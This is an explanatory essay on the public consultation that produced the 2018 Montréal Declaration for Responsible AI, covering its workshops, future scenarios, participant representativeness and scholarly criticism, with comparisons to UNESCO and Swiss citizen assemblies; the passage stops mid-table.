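# The Public Consultation Behind the Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI, and Its 2018 Report

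## Why the Université de Montréal consulted the public

The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence is a non-binding text of ten ethical principles for the people and organisations that develop and use AI. The Université de Montréal published it on 4 December 2018, after presenting an experts' draft to the public in a consultation that more than 500 people attended in person, mostly in Quebec. Three of the organisers, Marc-Antoine Dilhac, Christophe Abrassart and Nathalie Voarino, described the process, its results and a list of policy recommendations in a report published the same month (the 2018 report). The organisers called their method co-construction, meaning that citizens and interested groups would write the principles and recommendations with the experts. They say on the Montréal Declaration website that they wanted to produce recommendations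 with "strong democratic legitimacy".

### Who may write the rules

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the university and a pioneer of current AI methods, sat on the project's steering committee. In *The Montréal Declaration*, Bengio (2018) said that companies such as Facebook and Google had spent five or six years putting hundreds of millions of dollars into buying AI firms and building expertise in-house. Bengio thought the ethical questions that followed were political and belonged "in the sphere of collective decisions". One of his examples was software that directs police to high-risk neighbourhoods. More officers go there, they report more crimes, and the new reports reinforce the bias in the statistics. A computer scientist can explain this loop but has only one vote, like everyone else, on whether a city should use the software.

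Universities, companies, foundations and public bodies were meanwhile publishing their own ethical principles. *Le dialogue inclusif sur l’éthique de l’IA* (Noiseau, Lanteigne and colleagues, 2021), which Dilhac co-authored, observed that these organizations had rarely consulted citizens and named the Montréal Declaration as one of a few exceptions. *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, 2019) examined several high-profile statements and concluded that they adopt the language of AI's critics but fit it into a narrow, technologically deterministic view.

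Scholars disagree about whether the Montréal Declaration avoided this pattern. The legal scholar Raso (2024), in *Responsible AI*, treats it as a leading example of self-regulation, in which people close to the technology set the terms of debate about what responsibility requires. Ben Wagner, who criticizes AI ethics frameworks that have no institutions behind them, explicitly exempted the Declaration from that criticism in testimony to Canada's Parliament (openparliament.ca). His tests for a serious framework include external participation, external oversight and transparent decision-making. The Declaration's claim to be different rests mainly on external participation, so it depends largely on the public's role in the consultation.

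### From the draft to the launch

The project began publicly at a forum on the socially responsible development of AI, which the university held on 2 and 3 November 2017. About 400 people from AI, academia and government attended, according to *Montreal Forum Tackles Ethics in AI* (Travers, 2017). The organisers date the launch of co-construction to 3 November in the Montréal Declaration's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)*. Bengio dates the first draft to 2 November, but *The Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a notice from the AI safety research centre CHAI, also places the unveiling at the end of the forum.

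| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2–3 November 2017 | Forum; the university releases the preliminary declaration |
| January 2018 | Talks at a library, at the Université de Sherbrooke and at an event on AI in social work |
| 16–18 February 2018 | First workshop, with about thirty students at a winter school |
| 3 March 2018 | First citizen café (a public discussion, usually in a library) |
| 27 April 2018 | Last citizen café of the spring |
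| 14 June 2018 | The team presents the results of the citizens' deliberations |
| 25 September 2018 | Discussion with organisations from the arts and culture |
| 9 October 2018 | Workshop in Paris |
| 17 October 2018 | About 50 elected officials and employees from several unions discuss AI and work |
| 4 December 2018 | Launch of the Declaration in Montréal |

Raso writes of two years of consultations, but the organisers' dates give thirteen months from forum to launch, and the university's release *Developing AI in a responsible way* (2018) refers to "more than a year of work". The public took part for less of that time. Dilhac, in testimony on openparliament.ca, counted more than 20 public events over eight months, which fits the span from the February workshop to the union meeting in October. The organisers' website lists 15 workshops over three months, apparently the spring programme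 alone. The order of events matters more than the total, because the unions, the arts organisations and the participants in Paris all met after the team had presented its first results, and the union meeting took place less than seven weeks before the final text appeared.

### The organisers and their backers

Dilhac, a philosopher who specialises in theories of democracy and social justice, started the project and chaired its scientific committee, according to the OECD's profile *Marc-Antoine Dilhac*. Abrassart, a professor in the university's School of Design, led the work with citizens. Voarino, then a doctoral candidate in bioethics, was the scientific coordinator. The Montréal Declaration website lists fourteen members of the scientific team, including Bengio, the philosophers Christine Tappolet and Peter Railton, the privacy researcher Sébastien Gambs and the law professors Vincent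 Gautrais and Catherine Régis.

Raso finds the team multidisciplinary but too comfortable. It had no experts from race studies, disability studies, media studies or science and technology studies, fields with a long record of criticising technological systems, and Raso suspects that this make-up kept conflict out of the process. The criticism carries some weight because members of the same team, Dilhac, Abrassart and Pascale Lehoux (a professor of public health), also led the analysis of participants' comments and the drafting of recommendations. The organisers named a separate person, Lise Gauvin, to lead the evaluation of the process, though she was dean of the university's own School of Public Health.

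Two vice-rectors directed the steering committee. CIRANO's *Official Launching of the Montreal Declaration* (2018) lists its members, who included Bengio and Rebecca Finlay of CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. CIFAR and the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's public research funder, supported the project. Rémi Quirion, Quebec's chief scientist, said at the launch that the Fonds was involved because it already supported scientific expertise in AI and had come to see the ethical and social side of the field as part of its work. So organisations with a stake in the success of Canadian AI research also backed the inquiry into its ethics. This is fairly common in research funding, and it doesn't show that anyone distorted the results.

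### A draft with seven values

Participants did not start from a blank page. Experts in ethics, law, public policy and AI had already written the preliminary declaration around seven values:

- well-being
- autonomy
- justice
- privacy
- knowledge
- democracy
- responsibility

Meetup's *AI Ethics*, an invitation to a ninety-minute evening session on the draft, gives an example of how this worked. Participants were to read the sections on knowledge and democracy beforehand, choose one, discuss it in a group for fifty minutes and report back. The topics followed the draft's headings, and the remaining values were left for other evenings. (In the invitation's English list, the first value is "wellness" and the last is "accountability".)

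A practical reason to start with a text is that strangers who have an hour and a half can do more with one than with an open question about the ethics of AI. But whoever writes the text decides what the subject is, and a participant whose main concern falls outside the headings must first argue for including it.

A later project shows how badly participants can receive a text that experts drafted first. In 2020 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, commissioned an international dialogue on its own AI recommendation. The organisers' page, the Montréal Declaration's *UNESCO’s Open Dialogue On AI*, describes the same co-construction method and, again, a starting text by a committee of experts. Noiseau and colleagues, whose laboratory ran the dialogue, report that Indigenous participants from several countries called the process tokenistic. Some thought that UNESCO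 had fixed the agenda and even the results in advance, and they asked to be meaningfully involved from the beginning. UNESCO's draft already contained 58 policy recommendations, while Montréal's set out seven broad values, which left more room for changes. The final Montréal Declaration has ten principles, so at least the headings were open to change.

### Consultation, deliberation and co-construction

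The organisers used the words "consultation", "deliberation" and "co-construction" loosely in 2018, but Dilhac's group later distinguished them. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by Dilhac, Mai and colleagues for people who want to run such discussions, defines consultation as gathering opinions that people have already formed on a topic someone else has set. Deliberation is a reasoned exchange of arguments aimed at a collective decision, and it may change what participants initially wanted. It need not end in consensus, and a group can instead work out where its members agree, where they differ and why. In the guide, co-construction means involving citizens throughout the process of conceiving and creating something.

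A later Canadian project included both a consultation and a deliberation. According to Mila, the AI research institute in Montréal, the project first surveyed the public about its perception of AI, then held workshops on conflicts between values, such as security and privacy. The survey could measure how many people worry about surveillance, but not what they would accept in exchange for safety after hearing from someone who disagreed with them.

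The line between the two also depends on practical matters like time. For the UNESCO dialogue, Noiseau and colleagues ran some sessions of about two hours in a format halfway between a deliberation and a webinar. They judged that people could express opinions, but that the shorter time limited the exchange of arguments and the format was not fully suited to forming or changing preferences or reaching a common decision.

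By the guide's definitions, the Montréal workshops were attempts at deliberation but only partly co-construction, because citizens joined after the experts had chosen the seven values.

### Dilhac's three reasons

In testimony available on openparliament.ca, Dilhac told parliamentarians why the university had consulted citizens instead of relying on experts alone. Each of his reasons calls for a somewhat different kind of consultation.

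He first argued on democratic grounds that everyone must have an opportunity to speak about the deployment of AI, because it is spreading through all societies and concerns everyone. Taken literally, this requires events that anybody can attend, in many places and at convenient hours, and a way to contribute for those who cannot come. Free meetings in public libraries fit that description well, but an open invitation does not bring in a cross-section of the public. Noiseau and colleagues trace unequal participation in deliberation to people's economic situation, social class, education and cultural norms, none of which an open invitation removes. If the organisers want to say what Quebecers think, they need some form of representative recruitment, such as choosing participants by lot.

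The second reason concerns conflicts between values. Dilhac argued that in a diverse society, experts can clarify a dilemma and set the conditions for rational debate, but they have to design solutions together with citizens and the other parties concerned. He gave the example of medical data, where privacy may matter less than usual if using the data improves patients' health and each patient consents. Technical knowledge of a diagnostic system is not enough to decide how much privacy to give up for a better diagnosis.

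Consulting the public for this reason requires deliberation, because counting opinions does not resolve the conflict. Participants need enough information to follow the experts and enough independence to contradict them. Giving them enough information is hard. Buhmann and Fieseler, in *Deep Learning Meets Deep Democracy*, argue that the opacity of AI and the knowledge gap between experts and citizens undermine the conditions for deliberation. Raso asks how far the Montréal process allowed participants to dissent, and finds no answer in the public record.

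Dilhac has more faith in dialogue. Asked about bias elsewhere in the openparliament.ca record, he said that dialogue, including the meetings in libraries, makes arguments more rational and helps people notice the prejudice in them. He allowed that this might be a philosopher's preconceived idea. Noiseau and colleagues, by contrast, recall a participant in a consultation on nanotechnology who maintained that the technology's sole purpose was to control living things for private interests, and would not hear opposing arguments. The organisers eventually excluded him and attributed the episode to a failure of recruitment. He may have been a poor deliberator, but excluding him also removed his objection to the technology's purpose from the discussion.

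The third reason was trust. Dilhac said that only a participatory process can sustain the public trust that the deployment of AI needs, though participation alone is not enough. The claim that trust requires participation seems too strong in general, since people take medicines and board aircraft under safety rules they had no hand in writing. It is easier to believe that taking part gives people a reason to trust the outcome when the rules are new and the rule-makers have interests of their own. But 500 participants are a tiny part of Quebec's population. Everyone else's reason to trust would have to come from a public record of who took part, what they proposed, and which proposals the drafters accepted or turned down.

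Seeking public trust in AI is also in tension with leaving people free to reject it. Raso notes that backers of responsible AI often seek public trust so that more people will adopt the systems. Dilhac spoke of giving people "good reasons" to trust, which is a higher standard than reassurance. Yet the organisers described workshop participants as imagining recommendations "to allow a responsible rollout" of AI in Quebec. A group could attach strict conditions to a system under that brief, but it would have had to go beyond the brief to conclude that Quebec should do without the system.

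Dilhac considered companies very important stakeholders, but said they "must stop wanting to write the ethical principles instead of citizens and experts", or the legislation that parliaments should draft. He called this attitude widespread and thought it could damage public trust. The university kept the project in academic hands, but not completely separate from industry. Joëlle Pineau, one of the fourteen members of the scientific team, was both a professor at McGill University and the director of Facebook's AI laboratory in Montréal.

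## How the workshops, future scenarios and online consultation worked

Dilhac told parliamentarians that the consultation aimed first to develop ethical principles and then to formulate public policy recommendations. The workshops had to produce material for both, and they were open to anyone, including people who knew nothing about AI. So the organisers taught the basics first, gave each table a short story about the near future, and asked for proposals only at the end.

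### The three steps of a workshop

On the Montréal Declaration website, the organisers call the steps exposing, debating and suggesting. In the first step, the project's scientific co-directors, Dilhac and Abrassart, explained what AI is, what ethical issues it raises, what co-construction means and what they expected of citizens. They sometimes had help, as in Paris, where the computer scientist Laurence Devillers of Sorbonne University joined them for the opening talks, according to Université de Montréal's *Co-construction activities*.

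*Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, a later guide by several of the organisers, treats such preparation as essential because people need some digital literacy to deliberate about AI. Someone who doesn't know that a system learns from records of past cases is unlikely to ask who keeps the records. The drawback is that participants first heard which issues count as ethical from the people running the project. The later Canadian workshops described on Mila's website took a slightly different approach, giving participants a guide before a two-and-a-half-hour session so they could read it at their own pace and arrive with their own questions.

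For the second step, participants split into groups of five to eight, each with a facilitator, and discussed a foresight scenario, a short story set in 2025, then seven years away. The organisers developed scenarios for five sectors:

- education
- health
- smart cities
- justice
- work

Small groups give everyone time to speak, but they need a lot of staff. The roughly thirty students at the February winter school would have filled four to six tables. The website credits 21 people with supporting the organisation and facilitation, most of them from Université Laval in Quebec City.

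In the third step, each group moved on from its 2025 scenario and turned the issues it had found into recommendations for Quebec. The organisers describe their published examples as proposals "selected by the group", which suggests that each group discussed several and chose among them. They don't explain whether groups chose by vote or by general agreement.

### AlterEgo, Soline and the smart refrigerator

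One education table discussed a scenario set in 2025, in which an elementary school teacher works with AlterEgo, an AI assistant that can detect children with learning disabilities and recommend ways of teaching them. The participants asked how long the school had been collecting data on its students, who had access to it, and whether a child would have to live with the resulting profile throughout school. They considered the risk of discrimination very real.

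If AlterEgo flags a seven-year-old who reads slowly, the child may get useful help that year, and the next teacher will need the record to continue it. But the same record may lead that teacher to expect less of the child before they have met. The school can reduce this danger by deleting the profile early, but the child would then lose some of the help.

The group's published proposal was digital literacy training, which it called crucial because professionals, students and parents must all understand the consequences of using data. Such training could prompt a parent to ask what the file contains, but it would not give the parent a right to see the file or have it erased. The participants' questions about access and duration seem to call for rules granting such rights. The organisers published only one example from the table, so the group may also have proposed rules of this kind.

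In the health scenario, an elderly woman named Soline has dementia and lives at home with a robot, Vigilo, which monitors her condition, prepares her pills and talks with her. Her family can check every interaction and all the data at any time, which they find very reassuring. The participants recognised that staying at home was a priority for Soline and benefited the healthcare system. They asked whether relatives and medical staff would still be responsible for her care, and whether Soline really wanted her family to know everything about her. They proposed that research programmes support open-source algorithms, whose code others can inspect and reuse, to lower costs, increase transparency and avoid social and regional discrimination. This could help more people afford a Vigilo, but it would not give Soline any more privacy from her family.

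The smart-city table discussed a scenario in which a couple owns an appliance that plans the week's menu. The appliance is connected to their refrigerator, watches and phones, and their health insurer receives data on their sleep, energy expenditure and fat consumption. One question was whether their premiums would rise on a day they chose burgers and fries. Participants also doubted that people choose independently when an insurer is monitoring them. They proposed overhauling the Consumer Protection Act to prevent conflicts of interest, making the use of data transparent, and giving users a right to configure their connected devices. Of the three published proposals, this one responds most directly to the participants' worries.

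### How a story helps people reason, and how its author steers them

According to Dilhac's testimony on openparliament.ca, the team wanted to benefit from the "field expertise" of citizens as well as of people who work with AI. A scenario lets them apply that expertise to a concrete situation. Few people have a considered view on the principle of privacy, but many know how a school file can affect a child or how a sick parent feels about being watched. The future setting may also narrow the gap between experts and everyone else, since neither group has seen AlterEgo used in a classroom.

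A separate Quebec study by Pascale Lehoux, who belonged to the Declaration's scientific team, provides some evidence for this. *Deliberating as a Public Representative or as a Potential User* (Lehoux and Proulx, 2019) describes four workshops of eight to ten people and an online forum with 57 participants. Speaking partly as representatives of the public, participants discussed three fictional health technologies of the 2030s, including a robot for the elderly that resembles Vigilo. One participant, Sarah (a pseudonym), asked who would be legally responsible if the robot failed to give someone a medication.

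At other moments they spoke as people who might use the robot themselves. When one group criticised it as dehumanising, a blind participant, Theresa, replied that the people who help her are often exhausted and that the robot could give them a rest. Her experience drew attention to carers' needs, which the others might not otherwise have fully understood. Lehoux and Proulx conclude that each way of speaking corrects the other, and they advise moderators to ask for both. Their sample was unusually well educated (80% of those who answered the closing survey had been to university), so the study can't show that scenarios work as well for people with less schooling.

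Whoever writes a scenario has a good deal of control over the discussion that follows. In the story about AlterEgo, the software can detect learning disabilities, so a group is not led to begin with a child it has wrongly labelled. Soline already has her robot, and nobody in the published summary offers her a human carer instead. The couple's data already go to an insurer, which makes insurance central to the discussion. The organisers' website does not say who wrote the scenarios, but the experts it lists as consulted include specialists in educational technology, health innovation and industrial relations.

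After participants in Lehoux's workshops had listed the desirable and undesirable features of a technology, the moderator closed by asking how it should be improved. Participants were therefore expected to suggest improvements, much as they were in Montréal, where the brief was to recommend a responsible rollout.

Lehoux, Miller and Williams-Jones (2020) also draw on that study in *Anticipatory governance and moral imagination*. They found that participants challenged key elements of the scenarios and extended others. They also warn that the method has important limits, which its designers and users should acknowledge. It is unclear whether any table in Montréal rejected its scenario, because the organisers' published excerpts are only a few sentences each.

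### Raso's objection to scenarios set in the future

Raso argues that the consultation seems to have focused on future problems and abstract hypotheticals instead of tools already in use, such as those for border security, facial recognition and risk assessment. Tools in use produce evidence that a group discussing 2025 doesn't have, such as cases of misidentification, official decisions based on the tools, and complaints. In Raso's view, the Declaration's focus on the future makes technological progress look inevitable and its harms look theoretical, and it postpones the question of whether some technologies should be illegal. It also separates new systems from their predecessors, even though a system that learns from old data can repeat the biases in that data.

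Some of Raso's evidence, such as a 2022 court case on facial recognition and refugees in Canada, was not yet available to the organisers, but they had plenty of other material. In an article on the November 2017 forum, Travers described how the news organisation ProPublica had found racial bias in the risk scores that influence bail and sentencing in the United States. Bengio's example of AI in politics was predictive policing. The organisers could have paired each story with a documented case, so that participants discussing AlterEgo also considered software that had already sorted people badly.

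The three published scenarios nevertheless weaken the objection. Participants used them to discuss profiling, discrimination and the sharing of personal data with insurers, none of which had to wait until 2025. Participants at the smart-refrigerator table asked for changes to an existing statute rather than putting regulation off. A future date also does not make people forget the past, since Lehoux and colleagues found that their participants drew on it creatively to reason about what might come.

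Raso's criticism of who appears in the stories is more convincing. A pupil, a patient and a couple planning dinner all benefit from AI, so it is natural to ask how they could do so on fairer terms. A refugee whom border software misidentifies gets no benefit and cannot change the software's settings. A group that started with that case would probably have asked first whether officials should use the software at all.

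The justice scenario could change this assessment, but the organisers' website has no example from the justice or work sectors. The Montréal Declaration website also lists two workshops, on 22 March and 12 April 2018, in a bachelor's course at the Université de Montréal called "Enjeux éthiques et sécurité intérieure" (ethical issues and internal security). Surveillance and policing would have been obvious topics there, but the list does not record what the students discussed. Raso's claim about the consultation as a whole therefore remains plausible but unproven.

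### What the citizen cafés added

The same list includes eight citizen cafés, held in seven libraries. They appear separately from the "co-construction workshops" at places such as the Musée de la civilisation in Quebec City, and the list does not describe their format, which was probably similar. It has only 14 sessions for the spring, including the cafés, so the organisers' total of 15 workshops makes sense only if it counts the cafés too.

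The cafés mainly made the consultation easier to attend. Seven of the eight fell on a Saturday or Sunday, so people with an ordinary working week could go without taking time off. The workshops at the museum and at Montréal's Société des Arts Technologiques took place on a Friday and a Tuesday. Marie Martel, a professor of library and information science, brought knowledge of libraries to the working group on citizen deliberation.

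### The online consultation

The online consultation began months before the first workshop. Dilhac, quoted in *Exploring the ethical implications of AI* (Akif, 2019), said that the team submitted the first draft to the public online in November 2017. Online respondents therefore started from the experts' text and its seven values. They could, for instance, question the principle that AI development "should promote critical thinking and protect us from propaganda and manipulation", or suggest a principle the experts had missed. The online consultation was better suited than the workshops to correcting the wording, but less suited to finding problems that nobody had yet put into words. It was also open to people who lived far from Montréal or could not attend a meeting.

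It is hard to judge how much the online consultation contributed. Université de Montréal's *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* lists a summary of "online surveys and proposals received" as one of the six parts of the 2018 report, so people evidently answered questions and also sent in their own ideas. But neither that page nor Dilhac's testimony gives the format of the questionnaire or the number of replies. Bengio, in The Conversation's *The Montreal Declaration*, mentions consulting people on the internet but also gives no figure. Dilhac's total of more than 500 participants covers only those who came in person.

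A questionnaire is also consultation only in the narrow sense, because respondents do not deliberate with one another. People can deliberate online, as they did in Lehoux and Proulx's forum, where participants read scenarios, answered questions and debated with one another over time, leaving 355 comments. The Montréal organisers mention no comparable forum on their web pages.

Publishing the draft online let other people organise their own discussions. Abhishek Gupta, a machine learning engineer at Microsoft and founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, quickly arranged seven meetings to review the draft's principles. The Meetup evening on knowledge and democracy appears to have been one of them. Participants worked from the draft, without the university's scenarios, and Gupta's institute then wrote a report on it. Dilhac told Akif that Gupta and the institute had "no doubt contributed"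 to the Declaration's success, but he did not point to a passage that the drafters changed as a result.

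## Who took part and how representative they were

The organisers give the same attendance, more than 500 people, for two different periods. The Montréal Declaration website gives it for 15 workshops over three months and includes experts and stakeholders in the count, while Dilhac, on openparliament.ca, gives it for more than 20 events over eight months. Both can be true, but they leave it unclear how many people the autumn events added. The union meeting in October drew about 50. If 500 people had already come in the spring, the total must have reached about 550, not counting Paris and the arts discussion. If Dilhac's figure covers the whole programme and is close to 500, the spring workshops drew roughly 450 or fewer.

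Nantel (2025), in *Participation publique dans les projets d'IA et de numérique*, a summary of webinars for the Quebec research network Obvia, gives a third version, in which more than 500 people took part over one year in workshops, cafés and conferences. The November 2017 forum alone had about 400 people, so if Nantel counts it among the conferences, that would leave few people for the workshops. Nantel was probably restating the organisers' total loosely.

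The number of events is also unclear. The dated list on the Montréal Declaration website has 14 spring sessions, or 15 with a talk by Bengio and the ethicist Martin Gibert on 15 February. Counting everything from that talk to a conference presentation on 18 October gives 20. Dilhac also mentioned Brussels, which is not on the list and would make 21. The organisers don't explain how they counted, but the larger number seems to include events where people mainly listened.

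None of the totals separates citizens from experts. The organisers also do not say whether someone who attended two workshops was counted once or twice. They ran two workshops in the same undergraduate course, three weeks apart, and some students may well have attended both.

### Libraries, classrooms and a union retreat

The list says more about places than about people.

| Setting | Sessions in 2018 | Who came, according to the organisers |
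|---|---|---|
| Seven public libraries | Eight cafés, March–April | Not described |
| Musée de la civilisation and Société des Arts Technologiques | Two workshops, March–April | Not described |
| Haïti House | One discussion, April | Not described |
| Winter school of the Institut du Nouveau Monde, which promotes public participation | One workshop over three days, February | About 30 students |
| Undergraduate course on ethics and internal security | Two workshops, March–April | Not described, presumably the course's students |
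| Coalition for the diversity of cultural expressions | One discussion, September | Professionals from publishing, film, music and other arts |
| Canadian embassy's cultural centre, Paris | One workshop, October | People "from all horizons" |
| Union retreat | One meeting, October | About 50 elected officials and employees |

Four of the seven libraries are in Montréal, and the others are in Laval, Sainte-Julie and Quebec City. A neighbourhood library is less intimidating than a university seminar room, but it mostly attracts people who already use libraries or who noticed the event and were interested in the subject. All the listed workshops in Quebec took place in or near Montréal or in Quebec City, so people in Gaspésie or Abitibi had to rely on the online consultation.

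The team held one discussion at Haïti House, a community centre for Haitian Montrealers and the only venue on the list with a clear link to a particular minority. The list includes no event with an Indigenous organisation.

The classroom workshops may have reached people whom the cafés missed. Unlike library visitors, students who attended as part of a course had not chosen to spend an afternoon on AI ethics, so they may have been more indifferent or sceptical. But they were young and well educated, and had already chosen to study security.

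The autumn events involved people whose jobs AI could affect. The Montréal Declaration's *AI Retreat with the Syndicat de la fonction publique et parapublique* describes lectures by Abrassart and the computer scientist Simon Lacoste-Julien on AI and its ethics, particularly at work. The union represents Quebec public employees, whose offices may well adopt automated systems. The list has no comparable event for people in insecure work without a union. The Montréal Declaration's *Co-construction workshop in Paris* reports that participants there discussed fake news and democracy, the environment, and work. They could contribute good arguments, but their participation is not evidence that the consultation represented Quebecers.

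For *Leviers de renforcement de l'implication citoyenne dans la gouvernance de l'IA*, Nono Defo (2026) interviewed 24 people in the Montréal region about public involvement in AI for urban transport. Local officials thought that some citizens stay away because AI seems too complex. Experts put more blame on the events. They said that an overly technical format excludes non-experts, and that organisers must consider time, place and language. The study is small and concerns transport, but both explanations could apply to a café on AI ethics. The Montréal team began its workshops by teaching the basics, but this could help only people who had already decided to come.

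People like those in several of the scenarios would also have found it hard to attend. A group in a library can discuss what Soline might want her family to know, but a person with dementia is unlikely to take part, as is a seven-year-old with a learning disability. Carers, parents and teachers can speak for them to some extent, though in Soline's case the carers' interests are part of the problem.

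The organisers' web pages and Dilhac's testimony don't describe how the team recruited participants, and they give no figures for age, sex or education. The 2018 report may include this information. Without such figures, we can only guess from the venues that participants were more urban and more interested in AI than Quebecers in general.

### Why 500 volunteers are not a sample of 500

The consultation was less reliable than a small opinion poll because of how its 500 participants came to take part, even though opinion polls often question between 500 and 1,000 people.

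In a simple random sample, every member of the population has the same chance of selection. Suppose a pollster draws 500 Quebecers in this way and half of them favour some rule on AI. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.044

or about 4.4 percentage points. The 0.5s stand for the shares for and against (an even split gives the widest margin), and 1.96 is the number of standard errors that corresponds to 95% confidence. If the pollster repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the samples would come within 4.4 points of the true figure.

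The formula does not apply to volunteers. If half of Quebecers wanted to ban a certain AI system, but these people were only half as likely as everyone else to attend a workshop, perhaps because they expected nobody to listen, one participant in three would favour a ban. That is about 17 points too low. With 50,000 participants the random error would almost disappear, but the result would still be about 17 points too low if supporters of a ban were still half as likely to attend.

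Organisers can correct some of this error if they know how participants differ from the population. If too few people over 65 come, they can give more weight to those who did. That requires a record of participants' ages, and it works only if the older people who attended think like those who stayed at home. The Montréal workshops were not polls, however. Participants talked to each other for hours, so their views were no longer independent by the end, and the organisers have not presented the proposals as percentages of Quebec opinion. The greater risk is that other people may read a phrase like "over 500 citizens" as evidence of what Quebecers in general think.

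### Raso's questions about the record and the team

Raso finds that the publicly accessible record of the consultation does not show exactly who took part, what kinds of dialogue they had, what information reached the people leading the process, or how far participants could dissent.

The excerpts from the education, health and smart-city tables partly address the criticism about the dialogue, but the criticism about the participants holds for the website. A short table of their ages, occupations, education and home districts would let readers judge whom the workshops had reached, without the privacy problems of listing names.

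Dissent is harder to document, because summaries of what a group agreed on tend to leave out those who disagreed. Raso contrasts the Montréal process with the making of public regulations, where legislators, ministries and civil society groups put forward divergent views over many drafts. This picture of regulation may be too favourable, since organised interests can dominate it too, but people who read the successive drafts and objections can at least see what the losing side wanted. The Montréal organisers published proposals without minority opinions, so readers can't tell from them whether, for example, a participant opposed monitoring robots altogether.

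The full credits on the Montréal Declaration website partly counter Raso's complaint that the team lacked experts in race, disability, media, and science and technology studies. The team consulted 18 experts, including Jihane Lamouri, the diversity coordinator of the AI research institute IVADO, and Sylvain Bédard, a patient coordinator at a centre for partnership with patients. Camille Vézy, a doctoral student in communication, worked on both the deliberations and the analysis. Lehoux's research on how the public imagines health technologies is close to science and technology studies.

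The project consulted a diversity coordinator, but that is different from giving a scholar of race a say over the scenarios. The credits list no specialist in disability, and they identify only one workshop helper simply as "citoyenne" (citizen). Bengio overstated the breadth of the process when he said after the launch that it had included all forms of expertise.

The team's make-up matters partly because the participants may have been unrepresentative. A specialist in disability could have noticed that no wheelchair users had come, or rewritten Soline's story from her own point of view. A team without this knowledge has to rely on someone who has it happening to come to the library.

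### Seeking arguments instead of a mirror of the population

Supporters of deliberation can reply that participants need not resemble the population, because the aim is to find a wide range of reasons, and a good reason is no better when more people hold it. A poll would have recorded Theresa, the blind participant who defended the care robot in Lehoux and Proulx's workshops, as one answer among many.

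Members of the Montréal team ran a dialogue for UNESCO in 2020 that involved 611 people from 54 countries in two months. Noiseau and colleagues, who were part of that team, write that the aim of this dialogue was to find arguments on which people converged after exchanging reasons. They did not seek a sample that mirrored the population or results that would hold universally.

They nevertheless tried to control who took part. Local facilitators helped recruit participants, and each group was meant to have, as far as possible, equal numbers of men and women, several generations, people from marginalised communities and people from key occupations. Women made up 49% of participants, and 41% of those who answered a closing survey identified with a marginalised group. But 73% had a university degree, 65% of survey respondents were aged 18 to 34, and nobody aged 65 to 74 took part. These figures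 describe a mostly online, international project, so they can't replace the missing figures from Montréal. However, some of the same people did later collect this kind of data and published it even though it was unflattering.

The reply works well against anyone who demands a statistical sample, but less well against the worry that some arguments never came up because the people who would have made them were absent. Noiseau and colleagues found common positions in different cultures, but saw the pattern most clearly in countries with several deliberations, where participants had similar education, social class and knowledge of AI. Agreement among such similar participants is weaker evidence that an argument would convince everyone else.

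The Indigenous participants who called their inclusion tokenistic also objected that their session came near the end of the process. Noiseau and colleagues accept much of this. As far as they knew, UNESCO had not consulted Indigenous peoples specifically before its experts wrote the draft, and the team had too little time to arrange more separate sessions. In the sessions it did hold, including one for Mi'kmaq participants and two for women and non-binary people, participants shared concerns and knowledge particular to their groups. The team also asked facilitators to report positions that participants could not reconcile.

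The reply also depends on participants having deliberated. Nantel reproduces a scale of participation from the Institut du Nouveau Monde, the organisation behind the winter school. The scale classes citizen cafés as "dialogue", in which people compare their views, and citizen panels and juries as "deliberation", in which they form a joint opinion on a precise question. More than half of the listed spring sessions were cafés. If the groups at their tables wrote joint recommendations, as the organisers' general description suggests, these cafés went beyond dialogue as the scale defines it.

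### A Swiss assembly chosen by lot

In November 2025 the AI centre of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, brought together 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland for four days over two weekends. The final report, EPFL AI Center's *Assemblée citoyenne sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), describes how the organisers chose them. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 randomly selected addresses, balanced by age group and sex. Everyone at these addresses was invited to fill in a questionnaire about AI, which also asked whether they would join the assembly. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 were willing and available for all four days.

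The organisers then held a weighted lottery among the 177. They set targets for age, sex, education and political position, and adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection so that the final group would come as close as possible to all the targets. When someone dropped out, the organisers drew a replacement in the same way.

Because all 734 people had answered the same questions, the organisers could measure how the volunteers differed from the rest.

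| | All respondents (734) | Volunteers (177) | Assembly (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| On the political right (8–10 on a scale of 0–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| From the canton of Vaud, where EPFL is | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

*(The political figures leave out people who did not answer that question.)*

The Swiss volunteers were more educated, less right-wing and more likely to live nearby. Choosing people by lottery reversed the gap in education and reduced the others. Participants in Montréal may have been skewed in similar ways, since everyone who came was a volunteer or belonged to a class or organisation that the team visited.

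It did not solve every problem. About nine in ten of the people invited never replied, and the EPFL AI Center suspects that the technical subject discouraged some who felt unfamiliar with AI. The members were also unusually active citizens who voted regularly. And 40 people are far too few to measure opinion, since even a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15.5 points by the formula above.

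Montréal's open events involved more than twelve times as many people, in many more places, and a person with a strong grievance could attend without waiting for an invitation. A lottery can reach people who would never look for an event on AI, but it excludes most of those who want to speak. The Montréal team could have combined the two by keeping the cafés open and filling a few tables by lottery.

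Random selection also doesn't determine who teaches the participants. A professor from the EPFL AI Center introduced the assembly to AI, much as Dilhac and Abrassart did in Montréal, and on average members reported a more favourable view of AI afterwards. They may have learned that some of their fears were exaggerated, or they may have picked up their hosts' enthusiasm. In the closing questionnaire, they rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. They also had more control over the text than participants who start from an expert draft. They chose the five main issues and edited their 20 proposals, and the organisers published the wording unchanged.

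## What the 2018 report recommended and what came of it

After the workshops, the organisers replaced the draft's seven values with ten principles and added recommendations for public policy. This account of the recommendations is based on the university's launch release, the organisers' web pages, Dilhac's testimony and later scholarship, not on the full text of the 2018 report.

### From seven values to ten principles

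Five of the draft's values kept their place, four principles are new, and justice and knowledge no longer have headings of their own.

| Preliminary declaration | Final Declaration |
|---|---|
| Well-being | Well-being |
| Autonomy | Respect for autonomy |
| Privacy | Protection of privacy and intimacy |
| Democracy | Democratic participation |
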